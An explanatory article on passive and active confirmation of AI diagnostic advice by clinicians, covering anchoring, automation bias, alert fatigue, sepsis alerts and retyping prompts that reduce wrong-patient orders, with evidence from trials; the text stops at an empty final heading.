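# Active and passive confirmation in AI-assisted diagnosis: asking clinicians to state their reasoning

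## What are passive and active confirmation?

Passive and active confirmation are two ways of having a clinician accept or reject a computer's advice about a patient. In passive confirmation, the clinician sees a suggestion or warning and at most clicks to acknowledge or accept it. In active confirmation, the clinician has to enter something before continuing, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a reason, or a fact retyped from the chart. The distinction matters because a click gives almost no evidence of whether the clinician considered the diagnosis carefully or even read it.

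"Active confirmation" is a descriptive label, not a settled technical term. Researchers study the same practices under other names, including cognitive forcing and second-opinion workflows. The words "active" and "passive" also already have a different meaning in part of the literature on medical software.

### Diagnosis and the software that supports it

Diagnosis usually takes several rounds. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps as results come in. The working diagnosis is often a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. New information shortens or reorders the list. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician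 verifies the leading diagnosis by checking whether it accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. The clinician needs to reduce doubt only far enough to choose a treatment, and how far depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis would do.

Decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, warnings or suggestions during this process. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ji, Genchev and colleagues, 2021) lists the levels at which it can work: alerting, interpreting, critiquing, assisting, diagnosing and managing. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Khairat, Marc and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes systems that follow written rules, typically taken from clinical guidelines, from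 systems that learn patterns from past data. A rule might prompt for a clot test if the patient is breathless, has a fast pulse and had surgery in the past month. A learning system instead uses a statistical relation between past patients' records and their diagnoses, with no such rule written into it.

Large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text, can take in a whole case description and return a ranked list of possible diagnoses with arguments for each. Laboratory analysers and monitors supply data for the clinician to interpret, but current AI systems supply the interpretation itself, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. Language models can also respond to a sentence the clinician types, whereas a simple rule can compare a typed date with the chart but can make little of a sentence.

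### A breathless patient

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, with a sharp pain on the right side of her chest. Her temperature is 37.9°C and her heart rate is 112. The chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. Nineteen days ago she had a knee replacement, which is noted on the second page of her record. The hospital's AI suggests pneumonia.

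Pneumonia is a reasonable guess, but a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, can look much the same, and the two can occur together. Recent surgery and a fast heart rate count towards the Wells score, a common tool for estimating the risk of a clot. The National Academies list pulmonary embolism, along with anthrax and a tear in the aorta, among the diagnoses that clinicians most need to make early, because prompt treatment can do far more good than unnecessary treatment does harm. The threshold for testing for such conditions is low.

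Kwok, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Misdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism and missed pulmonary embolism*, reviewed 18 studies and found that 27.5% of emergency patients with a pulmonary embolism first received some other diagnosis. Pneumonia, bronchitis or a flare of chronic obstructive lung disease made up 37.4% of the wrong diagnoses. These figures are rough because the studies differed too much for a formal meta-analysis, so the reviewers simply added up the patients. A single case report, *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, shows how the mistake can happen. A 63-year-old woman had fever, chest pain and bloody sputum, and her doctor suspected a lung infection. She also had swollen legs and a raised D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, but the doctor attributed these to her age and a general tendency to clot.

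### How the doctor can go wrong

Several overlapping terms describe the ways in which the doctor treating the invented patient might miss the clot.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer seen or given on later judgement. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, measured something very like it in emergency departments, with no AI involved. They studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. In some visits, the triage nurse's note, written before the physician saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for other differences, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of these visits and 13.4% of the others. They also diagnosed it less often in the emergency department when the note mentioned heart failure (0.08% against 0.23%), yet within 30 days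 the two groups had about the same rate, 1.2% and 1.1%. The embolisms were therefore probably present at the visit and found later. The study is observational, and patients may have influenced both nurse and physician by describing their own symptoms as heart trouble.

An AI suggestion at the top of a screen is much like that triage note. *Do as AI say* (2021) found in experiments that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. The paper suggests anchoring as one possible explanation, since the displayed diagnosis may have directed physicians' attention to the features that fitted it.

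Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss what the automation did not flag. For example, if software that usually warns about clots shows no warning, the doctor may take that as reassurance. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it. It can happen without software, as when the doctor sees the fever and the hazy patch and stops looking before reaching the second page of the record.

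Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Identifying either requires knowing whether the advice was correct as well as what the doctor did. Accepting "pneumonia" is overreliance if the woman has a clot and no infection, but it is right if she has pneumonia. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) distinguishes trust (a belief about the system) from reliance (actual use of its recommendations), and calls reliance appropriate when it matches the accuracy of the advice. One doctor can also make both errors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), clinicians can reject correct AI outputs and accept incorrect ones that agree with what they already thought. This is a problem in the present case because a doctor who already suspected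 pneumonia has little reason to question the same diagnosis from the AI.

### Seven ways to put the advice in front of her

The least demanding design displays advice that the doctor can read or ignore, such as "Likely pneumonia" in a side panel. The advice may still influence her choice, though it is hard to tell how much. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's differential diagnosis. They chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and its top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9%. As the review notes, these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The clinicians had seen the list, so they may have agreed with it because it was right or because it swayed them.

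An interruptive alert moves the message to the middle of the screen. When the doctor opens the order form for antibiotics, a window reading "Likely pneumonia. Pulmonary embolism not excluded." covers the form. She has to close the window to reach the form, but she doesn't have to read it, and she becomes less likely to read it after seeing many irrelevant warnings (alert fatigue).

With click to acknowledge, the order does not go through until the clinician presses "confirm". The log then shows her name and the time, but nothing about the knee replacement.

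With an override menu, a doctor who departs from the software's advice must pick a reason from a short list: "patient already treated", "clinical judgement", "not relevant". A doctor who follows the advice skips this step, so who does the extra work depends on what the software recommends. If it recommends a clot test, the menu slows down a doctor who wants to skip the test. If it recommends treatment for pneumonia, the menu slows down a doctor who wants to order a scan for a clot. An override menu falls between passive and active confirmation, because the doctor has to give a reason but doesn't have to think of one.

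Re-entering a fact is clearly active. Suppose the doctor must enter the date of the patient's last operation before an order goes through. She has to look it up, and in doing so she sees the knee replacement. This works only if the required fact is relevant to the diagnosis. Entering the patient's date of birth would catch an order written in the wrong chart but would not help her catch the clot. Ji and colleagues studied a related design in three Shanghai hospitals, where software estimated clot risk from patients' records and reminded users to supply additional data. However, that software used the typed data to calculate risk, not to check the doctor.

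In principle, giving a free-text reason requires more from her. She answers the prompt "Why pneumonia?" with "fever, patch on X-ray, pain on breathing". Writing this may remind her that a clot could also explain the pain and the patch. But she could instead write "agree", and most forms would accept it.

In the most demanding design, the doctor reads the case and enters a full differential diagnosis before she sees the AI's list. She records her candidates, such as pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure, with the findings for and against each and the next steps she would take. This is called a commit-first workflow. In an AI-first workflow, she sees the AI's answer before she records her own, so it may influence her list.

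### Content, timing and checking

These designs are ordered from least to most demanding, but they also differ in what the clinician must produce, whether she produces it before or after seeing the advice, and who or what checks it. In their usual form, they compare as follows.

| Method | What the doctor produces | When | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed advice | Nothing | No set point | Nothing |
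| Interruptive alert | Nothing; she closes a window | After the advice | Nothing |
| Click to acknowledge | A click | After | Nothing; a log stores it |
| Override reason from a menu | A choice among ready-made reasons | After | Perhaps a later audit |
| Re-entry of a fact | A date, a weight, a heart rate | Before or after | Software, against the chart |
| Free-text reason | A sentence | Usually after | Often only a test that the box is not empty |
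| Full differential before the AI answer | A ranked list with evidence | Before | The AI's own list, if the design compares the two |

The content of a clinician's response, its timing and whether it is checked can vary independently. A hospital could ask for a free-text reason before the advice appears, or ask for a full differential and file it unread. A trial that compares a plain click with a typed differential that receives feedback changes all three at once, so a better result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

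Even careful experiments can have this problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 US physicians to work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. One group saw the AI's analysis first and the other recorded its own answers first. The groups differed mainly in timing, but they also differed a little in checking. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, a comparison of the physician's and the AI's analyses was a built-in step for the group that answered first but optional for the AI-first group.

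Clinicians get feedback on their stated reasoning only when something compares it with another assessment and shows them the differences. In the same trial, an AI system made that comparison. Physicians in the answer-first group wrote their assessments using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The model returned its own list of five diagnoses and seven next steps, along with a table marking each candidate diagnosis as the clinician's, the AI's or both, with a short critique. The physician then had to revise or keep the original answers. For the breathless woman, such a table might mark pneumonia as shared and pulmonary embolism as the doctor's alone, which would give the doctor a reason to ask why the AI had left it out. The comparison depends on physicians entering their reasoning. Six of the 70 participants did not follow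 the procedure strictly on every case, and one of the lapses that Everett and colleagues mention was pasting in the case without the answers, which leaves the AI with nothing to compare.

A closed loop can also miss a diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the AI lists. If both omit pulmonary embolism, the comparison shows agreement and the clot goes unmentioned. Checking a typed operation date against the chart avoids this problem because the chart does not depend on anyone's opinion of the diagnosis.

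### Two neighbouring vocabularies

Much of the relevant research uses the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design feature that makes a user stop and think before accepting an answer. The idea rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind that recognises patterns and a slow, deliberate kind that tests them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, give checklists, diagnostic time-outs and ruling out an alternative as examples. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forcing functions to medicine and aviation, and adds the example of having to name another hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis.

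Cognitive forcing and active confirmation overlap only partly. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on lay people choosing low-carbohydrate substitutes for foods in photographs of meals. One asked for an initial decision before showing the AI's suggestion, which is the commit-first form of active confirmation. Another showed the suggestion only to people who clicked for it. The third made everyone wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Waiting may force a pause, but the user produces nothing, so it is not active confirmation. A doctor can also meet the formal demand of active confirmation without stopping to think, by typing "agree" in a free-text box.

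Slow thinking also does not guarantee a right answer. The National Academies note that it cannot make up for missing knowledge and sometimes overrides a correct intuition. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles language models play in human decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

The other source of confusion is that part of the decision-support literature uses "active" to describe the software rather than the clinician. Khairat and colleagues call a system passive if it only highlights information, for instance by printing abnormal laboratory values in red, and requests no acknowledgement or action. They call a system active if it offers suggestions unprompted, as in diagnostic assistance. By that usage, software that suggests "pneumonia" for the breathless woman without being asked is active decision support, even if the confirmation is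 passive because it requires only a click from the doctor.

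## How well do warnings and click-to-confirm prompts work?

Clinicians override most medication warnings from hospital software, often rightly, because many are false or trivial. But they can get so used to overriding warnings that they dismiss the true ones too. Doctors often make a related mistake with AI systems that suggest diagnoses, accepting wrong advice even when they are free to check it.

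### Why most warnings of a rare condition are false

Suppose the hospital in the invented case installs software that warns of pulmonary embolism. Of the next 1,000 breathless patients, 20 have a clot. The software flags 90% of patients with a clot (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of patients without one (its specificity). It therefore flags 18 of the 20 patients with clots, but also 98 of the 980 without. Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 16%, are correct.

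That percentage is the positive predictive value, the chance that a given alert is true. It depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence) as well as on the software:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 200 of the 1,000 patients had a clot, the same software would produce 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts would be true. When only 20 have a clot, false alerts far outnumber true ones because the software wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 patients.

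A doctor who closes all 116 windows unread does the right thing 98 times, and each false alarm gives her a little more reason to close the next one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the result as a form of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook some that could have prevented harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient encounter rose. It also describes an academic medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The center withdrew the system and rebuilt it with stricter criteria, cutting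 the number of alerts by 75%.

The Epic Sepsis Model is widely used software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives its positive predictive value in an independent validation as 12%, or about seven false alarms for each true one. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it also missed two thirds of cases. Staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

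### Override rates and menu reasons

Clinicians override a warning when they go ahead despite it. *Using shared clinical decision support* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug interaction warnings ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. The systematic review *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) also found high override rates, but no consistent measure of alert fatigue.

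The missing measure is a serious gap because researchers can't tell from an override rate whether a clinician is tired or correct. In the example above, a doctor who investigated every alert and judged each one correctly would override 84% of them, and a doctor who read none would override 100%. The two rates are fairly similar, even though the second doctor ignored the alerts for 18 clots. To show fatigue, researchers would have to find that clinicians respond less and less to the alerts that deserve a response.

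Override menus ask the doctor for a reason, but that reason may only be a plan to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports what users chose when an alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart, or discuss the matter with the patient. These are reasonable steps, but the menu doesn't record whether the doctor took them. To check whether the measurement was repeated, an auditor would have to search the chart for a second reading. Users also put off another 182 alerts until the patient's next visit, 18 of them more than once.

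The 98 comments that users typed in the same study were more informative. Some users wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, some disagreed with the recommendation, and others wrote that another physician was responsible. A hospital could use the comments about drug intolerance to improve the alert, but it could not use "will review chart" that way.

Stronger prompts stop more orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert at one hospital. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0% (517 of 52,146). But the hospital did not assign the levels at random. Problems with dose or quantity mostly triggered warnings, while the hospital had downgraded doubtful indications to reminders, so doctors may have responded to the seriousness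 of the problem as well as the strength of the prompt. An intercepted prescription also does not show that the doctor agreed with the alert or that the alert was right.

### What optional checking leaves uncaught

Most medication alerts are short messages that warn of a problem with a decision the doctor has already made. A language model's advice usually comes before the decision, and the doctor chooses whether to check any of it.

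*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, measured how much bad AI advice trained physicians failed to catch. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left all six error-free for the rest. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

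Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases alone was about 28 points.

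Some of that gap may not be automation bias. The trial compared good AI advice with bad and had no group working without AI, so even doctors who rejected every error might have done worse because they lacked the good advice the other group had. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it, but it does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these doctors. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the researchers planted the errors, so the result depends more on the doctors' checking than on the model's ability.

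It is less clear whether experience protects doctors. In a letter to *NEJM AI*, reported in LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda say that physicians with more than ten years of experience were more vulnerable to the flawed advice than their younger colleagues. But only 22 physicians received that advice, so any such subgroup is very small. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

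Doctors may also follow advice they doubt. In the chest X-ray experiments of *Do as AI say*, 265 physicians each received inaccurate advice on two of eight cases. About 42% of the internal and emergency medicine physicians got both of those cases wrong, as did 28% of the radiologists. Yet the physicians felt less confident when they relied on inaccurate advice. Radiologists also rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy.

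*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a more extreme result from a 2026 preprint that tested 225 physicians on written neurocritical-care cases. When the researchers steered the AI's advice toward a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. The preprint reports that only two physicians detected the manipulation. It has not been peer reviewed, and advice written to mislead is probably harder to catch than an ordinary mistake.

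### Explanations and contrary evidence

Showing doctors why the AI reached its answer gives them something to check, but they still don't have to produce anything themselves. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in a 2023 randomized study with written cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

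Later studies found little benefit from explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students may lack the knowledge to judge an explanation, but explanations did not help specialists much either. In a study that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas behind the prediction, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

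Doctors might do better if they could see for themselves that the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that gave 223 physicians this chance, though the task concerned treatment, not diagnosis. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

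In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether the AI had labelled them "highly sensitive" or "low sensitivity". Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 (70 minus 20). Their average rating was too high for the "highly sensitive" group, at 69.5, and about right for the "low sensitivity" group, at 51, but they had still withheld a useful drug from 44% of the "low sensitivity" patients.

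In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Recovery was 70% with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest, and gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second. The high rate of natural recovery helps to explain the mistake. Physicians who followed the label and treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients saw many recoveries after treatment, and had few untreated patients whose recoveries could have shown them that the label was wrong.

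These conditions were artificial. The physicians had no patient histories or test results, and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI, so trusting it at first was not foolish. Vinas and colleagues also relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human source or saw no labels, so they can't show that the AI had any special influence. But the feedback was much faster and clearer than most doctors get. The breathless woman's missed clot, for example, might be found weeks later, at another hospital.

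### A traffic light next to the advice

Warnings can still help if they appear when the advice is probably wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of such a warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues that required no response.

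The first cue was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating and a colored light for the particular case. According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. Even a green light comes with the standard AI safety warning.

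Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain for a design that requires no action from the doctor, though the interval runs from almost no effect to a large one.

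The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, three with flawed advice and three with correct advice, so it does not show which kind of case improved. The cues may have led doctors to reject more of the flawed recommendations, which was the purpose of the trial. If that accounted for the whole gain, the improvement on the flawed cases would be about 15 points. But an encouraging color could also have made doctors more willing to accept correct advice, and a gain on one kind of case could have been partly offset by a loss on the other. The average also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light.

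The light does more than ask for attention, because it also shows the doctor a result based on three models' ratings of the answer. It should work best on errors that those models can detect, and planted errors may well be of that kind. If ChatGPT made a mistake unprompted, GPT-5.1 might make the same one when rating the answer, and so might the other two models. The light could then reassure the doctor about a wrong diagnosis. Doctors might also learn to ignore the light, since green requires full confidence from all three models and much correct advice therefore probably appears in orange. Six cases in a single session are too few for that habit to form. The trial, still a preprint, had no group that had to write anything down, so it can't show whether active confirmation would have done better or worse.

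### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm or dismiss

The best-known evidence from real patients comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to look for signs of sepsis in hospital records. Clinicians open a page in the system to record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters, about one for every 15. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

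This is a far better response than the 13% for the Epic model, and it fits the account of alert fatigue above, since the alerts clinicians answered were more often worth answering. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had made one version of TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. However, the two response rates come from different hospitals, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* notes that the systems also differed in training data and institutional support. The 38% is also based on the clinicians' own judgment, so it is not directly comparable with the Epic model's 12%, which comes from an outside validation.

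Adams and colleagues then examined whether faster responses to alerts were associated with better outcomes. According to Physician's Weekly, they studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before antibiotic treatment began. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply mortality of about 14%, compared with about 18% for the other patients. Patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

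The difference in mortality does not establish that confirming the alert saved lives, because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond early or late. A clinician who confirms within three hours is available, has looked at the record and believes that the patient has sepsis. Any of these could lead to faster treatment without the click. The comparison group combines alerts that were unanswered, confirmed late or dismissed. All of these patients had sepsis, so the dismissals were mistakes. Some of the difference in mortality may therefore arise because some clinicians recognised sepsis and others missed it.

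The patients may have differed too, since sepsis with typical symptoms is easier to confirm quickly and may be easier to treat. But the sickest patients also tend to get the quickest attention and are more likely to die, so the bias could instead hide part of a real benefit. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that appear in the records, but not for those that don't, such as how alert the team was that night.

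Sepsis alerts may well be useful overall. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91), but no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. That result reflects the effect of having any alert system, plus anything else the hospitals changed at the same time. To isolate the effect of confirmation, a hospital would have to show every clinician the same alerts and require a response from a randomly chosen half.

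## Does typing a fact or a reason prevent more errors than clicking?

Typing a fact prevents more errors than clicking in at least one setting. Hospital clinicians who had to retype a patient's details before ordering a drug or test placed fewer orders for the wrong patient than clinicians who only had to click. Asking for a written reason also changes what doctors do, but the cause is less clear because doctors who write a reason usually know that colleagues can read it. None of the trials below tested diagnosis.

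### Clicking against retyping

An electronic order for the wrong patient is usually a slip. A doctor has two charts open, or selects the line below the one she meant, and orders Mr Jones's blood thinner for Mr Johnson. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of two prompts designed to catch such slips. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of this research group's work, one group of clinicians saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and could continue with one click. Another group had to retype the patient's initials, sex and age before reaching the order screen. A third group had no prompt.

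The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians. Compared with no prompt, clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and retyping reduced them by 41% (odds ratio 0.60 after rounding, 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are rare, retyping would leave about 60 for every 100 that occur with no prompt. Dividing the two odds ratios gives odds about 29% lower with retyping than with clicking. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

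This is the closest thing to a direct test of active against passive confirmation in live care, but the two prompts differed in more than whether the clinician typed or clicked. The software could reject a wrong entry but not a thoughtless click. Retyping also took longer, adding 6.6 seconds to each session.

Retyping a patient's details can catch an error because it makes the doctor compare the patient she has in mind with the patient on the screen. Suppose she means to place an order for Mr Johnson but has opened Mr Jones's chart. If she types Mr Johnson's details from memory, they don't match the open chart and she can't go on. If she looks at the chart to find the details, she may notice the wrong name before she types anything.

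Lombardi (2016), *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, describes a project in the Bronx that asked doctors to type the patient's initials and year of birth. Near-miss orders for the wrong patient fell by 35% over eight weeks, and doctors told the project team that they often noticed the wrong patient before they had typed the details. But the prompt covered only about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's header visible. Lombardi points out that a doctor who copies the initials and birth year from that header without checking whose they are will pass the check with the wrong patient's chart open.

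The Bronx result is weaker evidence than the randomized trial because it comes from comparing one emergency department before and after the change. The prompt added 6.2 seconds per session at first but 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better, which suggests that practice makes retyping faster.

### Counting errors that doctors corrected themselves

These studies counted "retract-and-reorder" events rather than patients who received the wrong drug. In such an event, a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Software can find this sequence in the hospital's records without anyone reporting a mistake.

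Adelman's group telephoned clinicians soon after the sequence happened to check how often it meant an error. The clinicians confirmed that 170 of 223 events (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. The group then applied the measure to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient, or 58 per 100,000 orders. By that estimate, about one inpatient in 37 received an order meant for someone else. Hospitals relying on voluntary reports had been finding about nine such errors a year.

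The false positives probably make the prompts look a little less effective than they were. Of every 100 events in the group with no prompt, about 24 would not have been wrong-patient orders, and there is no reason to expect an identity check to prevent those. If false positives were equally common in every group, the 60 events in the retyping group included about 36 real errors, compared with 76 without a prompt. That would be a reduction of about 52%, and the same calculation gives 21% for clicking.

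A bigger worry is that the measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes these as near misses, caught before they reached the patient. In the *Measure Worksheet*, a review by the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, a committee member commented that the link to errors that do reach patients is unclear. A doctor who is too distracted to notice the wrong name after ordering may also be too distracted to benefit from a prompt. So although it seems reasonable to assume that noticed and unnoticed errors have the same causes, a prompt that prevents the noticed ones may not prevent the others.

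An identity check also addresses only a small share of order errors. In a year of orders at one large health system, Spector and colleagues found that clinicians cancelled 11,537 orders and reordered them for a different patient, but cancelled 112,114 and reordered them for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose or frequency. Retyping the patient's initials would have caught none of the errors in the second group, and to catch a wrong dose, the clinician would have to retype the dose.

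### Making the doctor wait

Some of the benefit of retyping may come from the extra seconds spent looking at the patient's details. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a prompt that required no typing. At the start of each ordering session in five New York emergency departments, a window showed the patient's name, birth date, record number and other clues, such as the bed and main complaint. Clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity and close the window.

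Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before, so clinicians had not just learned to ignore the window. The study was not randomized, but the initial reduction held up when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

The 30% reduction falls between the 16% for a click and the 41% for retyping. The time involved also falls between the two, as clinicians looked at the window for 4.2 seconds on average. Time could explain the differences, but so could the window's contents, which included more information than the alert in Adelman's trial, or the setting, since emergency departments have their own patterns of error. To find out whether typing adds anything to waiting, a hospital would have to randomly assign some clinicians to retype the details and others to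 look at them for the same 6.6 seconds before clicking.

Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physician time, or nearly 1,300 prompts at 4.2 seconds each. Each doctor spent about 2.1 minutes per shift on the prompts. Whether this time is well spent depends on how many of the prevented events would have harmed someone, which the study can't show.

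Clinicians also backed out of about one ordering session in 200 because they had the wrong patient, or roughly six back-outs for every retract-and-reorder event prevented. Some of them would presumably have noticed the wrong name anyway before placing an order, so counting back-outs could overestimate the window's benefit. Counting only retract-and-reorder events could underestimate it, because other clinicians who backed out may have been about to place orders they would never have retracted.

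### A photograph that asks for nothing

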